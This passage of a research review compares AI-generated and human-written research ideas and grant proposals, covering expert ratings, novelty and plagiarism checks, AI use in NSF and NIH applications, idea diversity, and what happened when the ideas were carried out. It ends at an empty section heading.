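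Guthrie and colleagues cite a similar view of grants, that reviewers can usually pick out the top 20–30% of applications but can't reliably find the top 10% within them. The evidence for the first part is less direct, because nobody carries out the worst proposals to see what happens. Li and Agha found that better scores were not associated with fewer little-cited papers, though NIH had already turned down most of the weak applications. Support for the first part comes from the specialists' accurate low scores in the Danish data, the rejected conference papers, and the fact that reviewers agree more about poor applications than good ones.

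So a low score is a fair reason to turn down a plan with serious flaws, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Choosing between two competent plans on panel scores alone is much harder to justify.

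## Do experts rate AI-written research ideas above human ones?

Studies comparing AI-written ideas with human ones usually have experts score them on paper, so the findings are only as reliable as those scores. In the first large comparison, experts found the AI ideas more novel but not clearly better overall. A later study of physics plans found no difference, and several other studies included no human ideas for comparison. The results depend heavily on how good the human ideas were, and most of the people who wrote them had little time or reason to do their best.

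### The 2024 study

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, to write or review research ideas. All the ideas were about prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing its instructions. Si and colleagues chose prompting because it needs little computing hardware and they wanted other researchers to carry out some of the ideas later. Each human writer chose one of seven topics, such as math or factual accuracy, and the AI system supplied an idea on the same topic. The human writers and the AI system filled in the same template, modeled partly on grant guidelines, with a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan.

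The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it searched an academic database, collected up to 120 papers and kept the most relevant. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas, each time drawing on ten of those papers and the titles of its earlier ideas. It was instructed not to repeat earlier ideas, but most were near-duplicates, and filtering them out left only about 200 ideas per topic.

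The model then compared these ideas in pairs to find the best, using five rounds of a Swiss-system tournament, in which each idea meets others with a similar record and earns a point for every win. Si and colleagues had tested this method on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and the model picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The 49 top-ranked ideas made up the main AI set. Si also picked 49 of the system's ideas by hand, to estimate how good the AI ideas could be with a better judge. The two sets shared 17 ideas.

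The 49 human writers were mostly PhD students, with an average of 12 published papers. They had ten days to write up an idea and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, with a further $1,000 for the five whose ideas scored best. Only 12 already had their idea when the study began, and the other 37 thought of one on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on before, so these were roughly middling ideas by their own standards.

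A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style and format, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The 79 reviewers were mostly PhD students and postdocs, and 72 of them had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. Some had also written ideas, but nobody reviewed their own. Each idea received two to four reviews, for a total of 298, and each review scored the idea from 1 to 10 on five measures. Reviewers earned $25 per review and spent about half an hour on each. The table gives the average score per idea. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap from the human ideas at least that large if the two groups didn't really differ, adjusted for multiple comparisons. Researchers usually call a gap significant if p is below 0.05.

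| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | p | AI ideas Si picked | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 5.78 | below 0.01 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 0.08 | 5.45 | below 0.01 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 1.00 | 6.41 | 1.00 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 0.58 | 5.57 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 1.00 | 5.32 | 0.06 |

AI ideas also led on novelty in two other analyses, one that treated each review as a separate data point and one that compared each reviewer's own scores for AI and human ideas. In both, AI ideas also had a significant lead on excitement, and on the overall score for the ideas Si picked. The figures in the table are more cautious, because several reviews of the same idea are not independent evidence. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human idea about two times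 in three.

The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility than the human ones, but the difference was not significant. With only 49 ideas in each group, the data are consistent with AI ideas being anywhere from about 0.8 points worse to 0.3 points better, a range too wide to conclude that the two were equally feasible.

Reviewers' comments suggest that the AI ideas had practical weaknesses. Many were vague about how to implement the method, used datasets that didn't fit the question, or left out an obvious comparison. One called for retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, although the system had instructions to consider feasibility. Reviewers found the human ideas closer to existing work and to common problems in the field, and sometimes more feasible than novel.

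The 2024 scores are a poor guide to how a current system would do, because models have since improved greatly, including at two things the system tested then did badly: judging ideas and varying them. The best language model Si and colleagues tried as a judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In *InsightPro* (2026), scores from GPT-6 Astra correlated with human experts' scores at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found that hypotheses from models that reason before answering were as varied as those of human authors, while other models' hypotheses were much alike.

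### Planning the same project

Si and colleagues' reviewers had to judge an idea and its plan together. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) held the idea fixed and compared only the plans. The study, hosted by the Kavli IPMU, a physics and mathematics institute at the University of Tokyo, covered eight projects ranging from gravitational waves to laser fabrication. An expert wrote each project's title, background and goal without help from AI. A graduate student or postdoc already working on the topic then wrote a one-page plan. Students from outside the topic gave the same material to mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and kept the first answer from each.

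That produced eight human plans and 24 AI ones. The human planners knew their subjects well, but some of their plans were thin, and Liu and colleagues mention no fee or deadline for the planners in their methods. The reviewers were four faculty members or senior postdocs, all among the paper's authors, and two AI models from mid-2026. They scored each plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, use of resources, and feasibility, which included the timeline and awareness of risk. The table gives the average of the four scores.

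| Who wrote the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |

Human reviewers gave the AI plans an average score of 3.51, nearly the same as the human plans. With only eight human plans, the true gap could easily be as much as half a point either way. The AI plans were weakest on feasibility, and reviewers complained that their timelines were unrealistic and given in round numbers.

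Although the averages were equal, the human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. A few weak human plans pulled the human average down, including one on gravitational waves that scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues found that the AI plans' lead was largest where the human plan scored lowest, with a correlation of −0.95. Much of that correlation is automatic, because they calculated the lead by subtracting the human plan's score. Still, the human average does depend on how much effort a handful of people made.

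Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans nearly a full point above the human ones, and preferred them in all eight projects. The gap was the same when an AI reviewer scored the plans before guessing who wrote them. The models did not favor their own maker's work, since both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. Bao and colleagues found a similar bias: LLM judges (language models that score texts in place of human reviewers) rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Higher scores for AI ideas are therefore weak evidence that those ideas are better when only LLM judges have compared them with human ones.

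Reviewers could often tell whether a person or an AI had written a plan. The human reviewers identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, though individual reviewers ranged from 59% to 88%. They took a tidy five-step structure, machine-learning buzzwords and a lack of citations as signs of AI, and insider jargon or citations of specific papers as signs of a person. The two AI reviewers got all 32 right. Si and colleagues' reviewers did no better than chance, which may be because a model had rewritten everything they read, whereas Liu and colleagues only asked ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in the human plans.

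### Google's AI co-scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes well beyond a single prompt, using several AI agents built on Google's Gemini models to work on a research goal set by a scientist. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them for correctness and novelty using web search. A third runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in simulated debates and earn Elo ratings, which rise with each win, as in chess. Other agents rewrite the strongest hypotheses, group similar ones together and turn the criticisms into advice for the next round.

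The reviewing agent needed web search to judge novelty. Google's team tested it on ideas that scientists had already published, and it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14, meaning "very likely novel," without search and 2.38 with search.

Seven biomedical experts set 15 research goals and wrote their own "best guess" at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than these guesses, but the ratings came from its own tournament, with no human judges. The experts' guesses were also much less developed than full proposals.

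For 11 of the goals, the experts ranked hypotheses from Co-Scientist and three other AI models without knowing which was which. Google reports that they preferred Co-Scientist, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would give an expected average of 2.5, and with 11 goals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Co-Scientist also had the highest scores of the four for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

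The evaluation closest to grant review used 78 proposals to treat cancers with drugs that doctors already use for something else. Co-Scientist wrote each proposal in the format of NIH's Specific Aims page, the one-page summary that opens a research plan. Nine cancer and blood specialists, in two groups, rated how far they agreed with 15 statements adapted from NIH's criteria. Both groups agreed or strongly agreed with most of the statements, and the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.745. That correlation is high for expert review, perhaps because all nine worked at the same institution.

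These ratings can't show that AI proposals are better than human ones, because all 78 proposals came from Co-Scientist. None had a human author to pay or identify. An oncologist had removed the implausible proposals beforehand, which Google's team concedes may have raised the ratings. Funders' panels don't get this expert screening, although applicants do some of it when they drop their worst ideas.

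The statements were also easier to satisfy than NIH's criteria. The team reasoned that a language model has no hands-on experience or unpublished results, so they emphasized logic, citations and factual accuracy. They left out statistical power, the budget and the investigator. One proposal suggested treating colon cancer with lapatinib, a breast cancer drug. In its published ratings, the clinicians strongly agreed with 11 statements, agreed with three, and were neutral only on whether the laboratory experiments would yield meaningful insights. An NIH reviewer could treat that doubt as a serious flaw, but here it was one of 15 items.

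### Other fields and newer models

More recent studies cover more fields and use newer models, but few directly compare AI and human ideas. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate over 4,400 ideas from their system, SciMuse. Each idea was for a joint project between the group leader and an unnamed colleague, and the leaders rated only how interesting it was. They are more senior than Si and colleagues' reviewers and routinely assess proposals, but every idea they rated came from SciMuse, so their ratings don't show how the ideas compare with human ones.

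Bao and colleagues asked scientists who had recently published in biology, medicine, chemistry or social science to rate AI hypotheses about the puzzle their own paper had addressed. The models were given the puzzle but not the scientists' hypotheses. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. Ratings were lowest in social science, though the differences between fields were small. The scientists didn't rate human hypotheses, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred those to the AI ones. It does have the best evidence on what makes a scientist want to pursue an idea.

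Studies that use the latest models mostly compare AI systems with one another. In *InsightPro*, three experts scored 72 ideas that six systems had produced with GPT-6 Astra. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used only LLM judges to test GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study of finished research that seems to contradict Si and colleagues' 2024 finding. In the study, 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced more rigorous research than humans but introduced far fewer novel concepts. However, Si and colleagues' reviewers judged novelty from a short text, partly by what they had already read, although in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new.

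### Why a more novel idea may not be a better one

The studies' rating forms cover NIH's two scored factors unevenly.

| Rating form | Factor 1: importance and innovation | Factor 2: rigor and feasibility | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Novelty, excitement | Feasibility, expected effectiveness | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | None | All four aspects | Average of the four |
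| Gottweis and colleagues, 11 goals | Novelty, impact | None | Rank among four AI systems |
| Gottweis and colleagues, drug proposals | Medical need, gap in treatment | Most of the 15 statements | None |
| Gu and Krenn | Interest | None | Interest is the only score |
| Bao and colleagues | Novelty | Feasibility, probability of being true | Willingness to pursue |

Only the impact rating comes close to NIH's main question of how valuable the results would be if the project succeeded. Excitement and interest are weaker substitutes. Gu and Krenn point out that an idea can be important yet obvious, or interesting yet impractical. The drug form's five statements on significance and innovation don't cover whether the idea is new. Originality appears only in one of the ten statements on rigor and feasibility.

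The AI ideas' clearest advantage in the 2024 study was novelty. NIH no longer scores novelty separately, so the same reviewers might have found no difference if they had used NIH's form.

Si and colleagues' reviewers seemed to reward novelty. Their overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and 0.85 with excitement, but only 0.10 with feasibility. The AI ideas scored 0.76 points higher than the human ones on novelty, so based on the novelty correlation alone, they should have scored about half a point higher overall. They scored only 0.14 higher. Chance may explain some of the shortfall, which also fits the reviewers' complaints about vague methods and missing comparisons. Those flaws would lower an idea's overall score without making it less novel.

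Novelty is also easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special guidance, wrote ideas that their LLM judges scored high for novelty but well below the other systems for quality, a failure they call "novel-but-empty." In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found that when researchers carried out both AI and human ideas, the human ones did better on many measures.

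How much raters value novelty also depends on whether they would have to do the work. Bao and colleagues asked scientists how willing they were to pursue each hypothesis. With the other ratings equal, a hypothesis rated one point more likely to be true, on a scale of 1 to 9, scored 0.31 points higher on willingness. An extra point of novelty added only 0.12, about the same as an extra point of feasibility. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Si and colleagues' reviewers had no stake in whether the ideas worked, so they risked nothing by rating a striking one highly. Grant reviewers are somewhere in between, since they don't do the work but do recommend how to spend money.

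### Why the comparisons are uneven

Si and colleagues compared 49 human-written ideas with the top 49 of 28,000 generated by the AI system, or about 1,400 without near-duplicates. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes this as a comparison of two ways of producing and selecting ideas, and advises researchers to report how many ideas each side generated and how they chose among them. Producing many ideas is a strength of AI systems, so there is no reason to forbid it. But people select too, and a scientist with ten ideas will normally send the best one to a funder.

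Selection may have mattered more than whether a person or an AI wrote the ideas. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand scored 0.49 points higher overall than the ones the model picked, while the model's picks scored only 0.14 higher than the human ideas. Si might well have raised the human scores too by collecting ten ideas from each person and choosing among them.

The human writers also had much less at stake than grant applicants. They were paid $300 for about five hours' work, which produces a different kind of idea from one that a researcher expects to spend the next four years on. Liu and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters, because reviewers ranked the human plan above the AI versions when the human planner had written it in detail.

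It is hard to hide from reviewers which ideas came from AI. Even after the rewriting, Si and colleagues' AI ideas were about 30% longer than the human ones (1,186 words against 902) and may have looked more complete for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues asked reviewers to guess who had written each plan before scoring it, so reviewers who dislike AI writing could have marked down the plans they had just attributed to AI. Some scientists do seem to be prejudiced against AI ideas. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability.

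Reviews are noisy even when reviewers are fair. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and checked whether the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, where 50% is chance. The same test gave 66% and 71.9% for two machine learning conferences, where reviewers had finished papers to read. This noise doesn't favor AI or human ideas, but it could have hidden a moderate gap in feasibility or overall quality in these studies.

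Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Si, who picked the second set of AI ideas, had expected AI to win, as disclosed in the paper. The other two authors expected no difference. Google's staff evaluated Google's own system. These facts don't make the results wrong, but they are reasons for outsiders to repeat the work.

Published papers can provide a stronger human comparison. When reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) scored AI proposals and papers from 2026 without knowing which was which, most of the differences favored the papers. But papers may be too strong a comparison, because researchers mostly write up the projects that worked. Proposals that applicants had already sent to a funder would be closer to what a panel sees, since applicants wrote them with a grant at stake and before anyone knew the results.

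## Are AI-written ideas as original as they look?

In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers scored AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. A reviewer who gives an idea 8 out of 10 for novelty has to believe that nobody has published anything much like it, but few reviewers search the literature before they score. Most of the reviews in that study linked to no existing papers, and a longer search might have shown that some of the ideas were old. Even if every idea were new, they might be so similar that a funder who paid for ten would get only about three distinct ones.

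### Searching for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-written research documents had copied earlier work, and to look for that work. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with Si and colleagues' system, and 12 experts each chose three to read from five close to their own subject. The other 14 came from earlier papers, which had published them to show what their systems could do. Experts often spent more than an hour on a single document.

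In Gupta and Pruthi's study, experts scored 50 AI-written research documents from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (the method matches an earlier paper's point by point). A 4 meant that the document had borrowed significantly from existing work. The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or 5 and only two a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed, and these authors confirmed 12 of the 18 (24% of all documents). Reviewers in an earlier study had read one of the copied proposals, about "semantic resonance," without noticing its source.

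Copying on that scale could have reversed the 2024 result. If reviewers had recognized the sources of 24% of the AI ideas and scored those ideas 2 for novelty, while the rest still averaged 5.62, the overall AI average would have fallen to about 4.75, just below the human ideas' 4.86. Some human ideas would probably have lost points too.

The study's main weakness is that its experts read no human-written documents, so nobody knows how many of those they would have judged to be copied. People who expect copying will find more of it in anyone's work. When reviewers of the paper raised this, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search the peer reviews of 990 human-written conference papers for complaints about copying. Roughly 3% of the papers had received serious ones. But the reviewers of those papers weren't looking for sources, so 3% is probably too low, and the true gap between AI and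 human copying could be much smaller than the gap between 24% for AI and 3% for humans.

The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 documents, so chance alone makes any rate from about 14% to 37% plausible. Experts chose documents near their own work, where sources are easier to spot, and a source paper's author may be quick to see copying. Most of the documents came from a single system built in 2024, and systems that check their ideas against the web, as Google's Co-Scientist does, may copy less.

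A smaller check with a newer model gave a similar result. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor spent about five hours judging 30 pairs of ideas without knowing their sources. In each pair, one idea came from a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other from a conference paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. The professor found the human idea more novel in all 30 pairs and judged none of the AI ideas novel. The comparison favored the human ideas, which were among the best at a leading conference, while the AI system had no access to the literature. Still, in 25 of the pairs, an LLM judge had failed to pick the human idea, and Sternlicht and colleagues found such judges' assessments of novelty very unstable.

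Gupta and Pruthi tested whether software could catch plagiarism in 480 proposals, each of which a language model had written by deliberately copying one paper. They tried general language models, with and without a search engine for scientific papers; OpenScholar, an AI system for searching the literature; and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. None was accurate enough to rely on unless the researchers supplied the copied paper. Finding the source was harder than comparing the proposal with it, because a language model can describe the same method in entirely different words.

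A model can arrive at a known method without copying any particular paper, so "plagiarism" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. This makes little difference to a funder, because funding a study that someone has already done produces a replication at best.

### What happens in real grant applications

Scientists also use AI to write their own proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 5,700 confidential applications to NSF and NIH from two large US universities, including rejected ones, which agencies normally keep secret. They also examined the public records of about 131,000 awards. All the applications and awards were from 2021 to 2025.

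To detect AI use, they took 6,000 abstracts per agency from grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. They then compared how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions. Words such as "crucial" were more common in the AI versions, and plainer words such as "develop" in the human ones. If AI has modified a share α of the sentences in a set of abstracts, each word should appear at this rate:

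observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

If "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in newer abstracts, then α, the estimated share of AI sentences in those abstracts, is 0.2. Qian and colleagues found the α that best fitted all the words together. α was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Among grants that started in 2023 or later, one group of abstracts had almost no signs of AI and another had α values clustered at 10–15%. The method can't detect whether someone used a chatbot to think of the idea and then wrote the text alone.

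They measured how distinct each project was with a program that places texts on similar topics close together. For each abstract, they calculated the average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked these distances within each year from 0 (most typical) to 100 (most distinct). They compared abstracts at the 25th percentile of AI involvement with those at the 75th, adjusting for year, field, funding and investigator.

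| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness of awards | About 5 points lower with more AI | About 4 points lower with more AI |
| Chance that an application succeeds | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher with more AI |
| Papers in the first year or two | No clear difference | About 5% more with more AI |
| Highly cited papers | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Applications with more AI involvement were also closer to past awards at both agencies. The shift in distinctness is modest, comparable to moving from 50th to 55th in a line of 100. The gain at NIH is larger than it sounds because NIH funds only about 13% of applications, though the rate at these two universities may be higher.

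More stock phrases could make texts look alike even if the ideas were as varied as before. To test this, Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them, and found that their average distance from past awards hardly changed. So the projects themselves, and not only the prose, seem to be more typical.

The result depends somewhat on the detector. When the team rebuilt it with text from Claude, Gemini and Llama instead of GPT-3.5, the findings were broadly similar, except that the link between AI use and distinctness was not significant with the Gemini version. They suggest that Gemini was a poor match for the ChatGPT text of 2023. But the Claude model they used also dates from 2024, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

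### Did AI cause the drift?

Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's projects with the same person's other projects, so the pattern can't simply reflect bolder scientists avoiding AI. But one person may use AI differently for different projects. A psychiatrist might spend months writing an unusual proposal alone, then have a chatbot draft a safe follow-up to an earlier grant the week before the deadline. The follow-up would contain more AI text, resemble past awards more closely and be more likely to win NIH funding, even if the chatbot had written the sentences without contributing any ideas.

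The paper acknowledges this and reports only correlations. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026), an article from the team's own business school, goes further and describes AI use as shaping the ideas scientists pitched. That may be true, but the data can't establish it. Testing it would require randomly assigning applicants to write with or without AI and comparing what they proposed.

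It is also unclear why AI-assisted applications had an advantage at NIH but not at NSF. They were closer to past awards at both agencies, so a general penalty for novelty doesn't by itself explain the difference. NIH panels may penalize novelty more than NSF panels do, or clear, conventional prose may matter more to them. Qian and colleagues mention NIH's emphasis on preliminary data as a possible reason, but didn't test it.

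### Ten ideas with the variety of three

Originality also has to be measured across a whole set of ideas. Suppose 100 psychiatrists each ask a chatbot for a new explanation of why an antidepressant helps only some patients, and it suggests gut bacteria to 60 of them. If nobody has published on the subject, a panel that scores the 60 proposals one at a time could give each a high mark for novelty, even though they all contain the same idea.

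Asking several different AI systems helps less than one might expect. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI each read 102 papers and write ten new hypotheses to extend each one. They measured how similar the hypotheses were, where 1 means identical, and calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set contains. Ten identical ideas score 1, ten unrelated ideas score 10, and two groups of five copies score 2.

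| | Materials science papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of ideas from the same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of ideas from different providers' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Distinct ideas in ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The formula for the Vendi score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between ideas, divided by the number of ideas. They add up to 1 and show how evenly the set spreads over independent directions. If every pair among n ideas has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the others are each (1 − s)/n. For ten ideas with a similarity of 0.72, V comes to about 3.1, and at 0.64 it rises only to about 3.8. These are close to the measured figures for materials science. Switching from one model to ten lowers the similarity too little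 to add even one more distinct idea.

Bisht and colleagues attribute the similarity to training that rewards answers people already agree with, but their experiment didn't test that. It also had no human comparison group. Ten scientists who had just read the same paper might suggest similar follow-ups, and some similarity is inevitable when all the ideas concern the same subject.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compare AI research ideas with human ones in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that the paper probably built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to nine AI models, and each model proposed its own idea. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed, such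 as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a lack of evidence. The categories drew on guidance from NSF, NIH and DARPA, among others.

Depending on the model, 47.1–64.2% of the AI ideas started from the observation that two bodies of work were disconnected and needed connecting, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues also measured how evenly each source's ideas were spread over the seven kinds of gap, on a scale from 0 (all of one kind) to 1 (every kind equally common). Human ideas scored 0.93, and the AI models' ideas scored 0.55–0.76.

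Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were good individually but narrow as a collection. The model that did the sorting rated them about as specific as the human ones and slightly less formulaic, but they scored only 0.74 for spread. A reviewer who read only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the collection lacked variety.

The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. The instructions told the models to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages them to connect those papers, while the human authors had no such instruction. Published papers also come from thousands of different people, so it might be fairer to compare one model with one research group. But a funder would face much the same comparison if its thousands of applicants all used the same few models.

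Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as human ones. This seems to contradict the other study's finding, but the two studies measured different things. A model could propose a different mechanism for every puzzle and still justify every project by saying that two literatures need connecting.

### Can different reading make ideas more varied?

If models return to the same ideas, giving them different papers to read might help. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics. It compared giving a model no papers with giving it eight papers chosen in one of five ways, such as picking the most cited or following one paper's references.

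In the main comparison, which used four models from 2025, ideas written from the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9% less varied than ideas written without any papers. But when the team pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods produced 10.2–18.1% more variety. Scores for the quality and novelty of individual ideas changed much less, so anyone who looked only at those scores would have missed most of the effect.

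The team also removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the text of its idea. In 79% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on the motivation, central idea, approach and test plan. This may explain why ideas written from the same set of papers were so alike. The measurement is biased toward the first paper in the list, which tended to get more than its share of the influence even after the team shuffled the order.

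Giving models varied papers to read may already matter less. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same developers' 2026 models, ideas written without papers had become more varied, and supplying papers no longer helped on average. Asking models to be more creative isn't enough either. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested models on general creative tasks, found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered together.

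### Novel to reviewers, close to past awards

Experts rate AI ideas as novel, yet AI-assisted proposals are more similar to past awards. One reason is that the AI was used for different purposes. Si and colleagues instructed their system to produce something new and not to build on the papers it read. A grant applicant wants to win and may ask a chatbot to make a proposal clearer or more like successful ones. Most applicants also bring their own idea, so the proposal reflects their caution as well as the model's tendencies.

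A reviewer also compares an idea with the papers that come to mind, while Qian and colleagues compared each abstract with everything an agency had funded in one year. A plan to link gut bacteria to antidepressants might surprise a psychiatrist and still be typical of NIH grants, since the agency funds a lot of work on both. The habit of connecting separate literatures would produce many ideas like this, which pair popular subjects the reviewer has never seen together.

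Neither comparison would reliably expose a copied idea. If a proposal reworded an obscure paper on a subject the agency had never funded, it could impress the reviewer and also rank among the most distinct proposals of its year. Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to spend an hour or more looking for the original to catch such cases.

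## Do AI-written ideas work when someone carries them out?

Reviewers who score a written idea are guessing how the work would turn out. Checking their guesses means doing the research, which often takes months. In the largest study to try this, AI ideas scored higher as written proposals but lost that lead when people carried them out. AI systems have done far better on problems where a computer can score each attempt within hours.

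### Forty-three ideas carried out

For their 2025 study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry out ideas about prompting from the 2024 comparison. Each recruit named preferred topics, and the team assigned them a random idea on one of those topics without revealing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. Random assignment kept recruits from picking the most promising ideas. Recruits could change details such as the dataset, but they had to keep the method.

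Of the 66 people who started a project, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ones. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, and one had an idea too vague to carry out. Those who finished worked 103 hours on average, were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and handed in their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, without knowing whether the ideas came from people or AI. They rated the projects based on AI ideas about as faithful to the original idea as those based on human ideas (6.42 against 6.48 out of 10) and the code equally good, so careless work probably doesn't explain the results.

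The table compares the average scores that the same ideas received on paper in 2024 and after someone had carried them out.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

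Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on all four measures, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. The AI ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on every measure. They also finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, those gaps could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas' lead on paper was misleading, but weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

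Luck probably exaggerated the drop in the AI ideas' effectiveness scores. Among the projects that recruits finished, the AI ideas had led by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, but among all the 2024 ideas they led by only about 0.4. Either generous reviewers had scored the finished AI ideas, or those ideas were evidently better than the rest. Scores that are partly luck tend to move back toward the average when new people review the same work. This could explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the AI and human drops in effectiveness, leaving at least one point unexplained.

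### Why the AI ideas lost ground

Reviewers had often scored the ideas as if they would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea in 2024: "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Once there were results, nearly all the reviewers considered them. One complained that an AI-written method for more empathetic answers barely improved on a basic prompt. Others pointed out missing comparisons with well-known methods, unusual measures of success or high computing costs. Reviewers had rarely raised such problems when they had only the plan.

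The recruits also had to scale back six of the 24 AI ideas, replacing human judgment of a model's output with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed this change. One AI plan called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised in 2024. Without those raters, the finished project drew criticism for relying on a language model's judgment. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the six don't explain the result. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

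The study covers only short projects in one kind of research, and its ideas came from a 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The ban on changing the method kept the comparison clean but made the projects less realistic, since researchers normally revise a method that isn't working. An idea that needed 300 hours of refinement would have looked like a failure. Nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale with a current model and human experts carrying out the ideas.

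### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses

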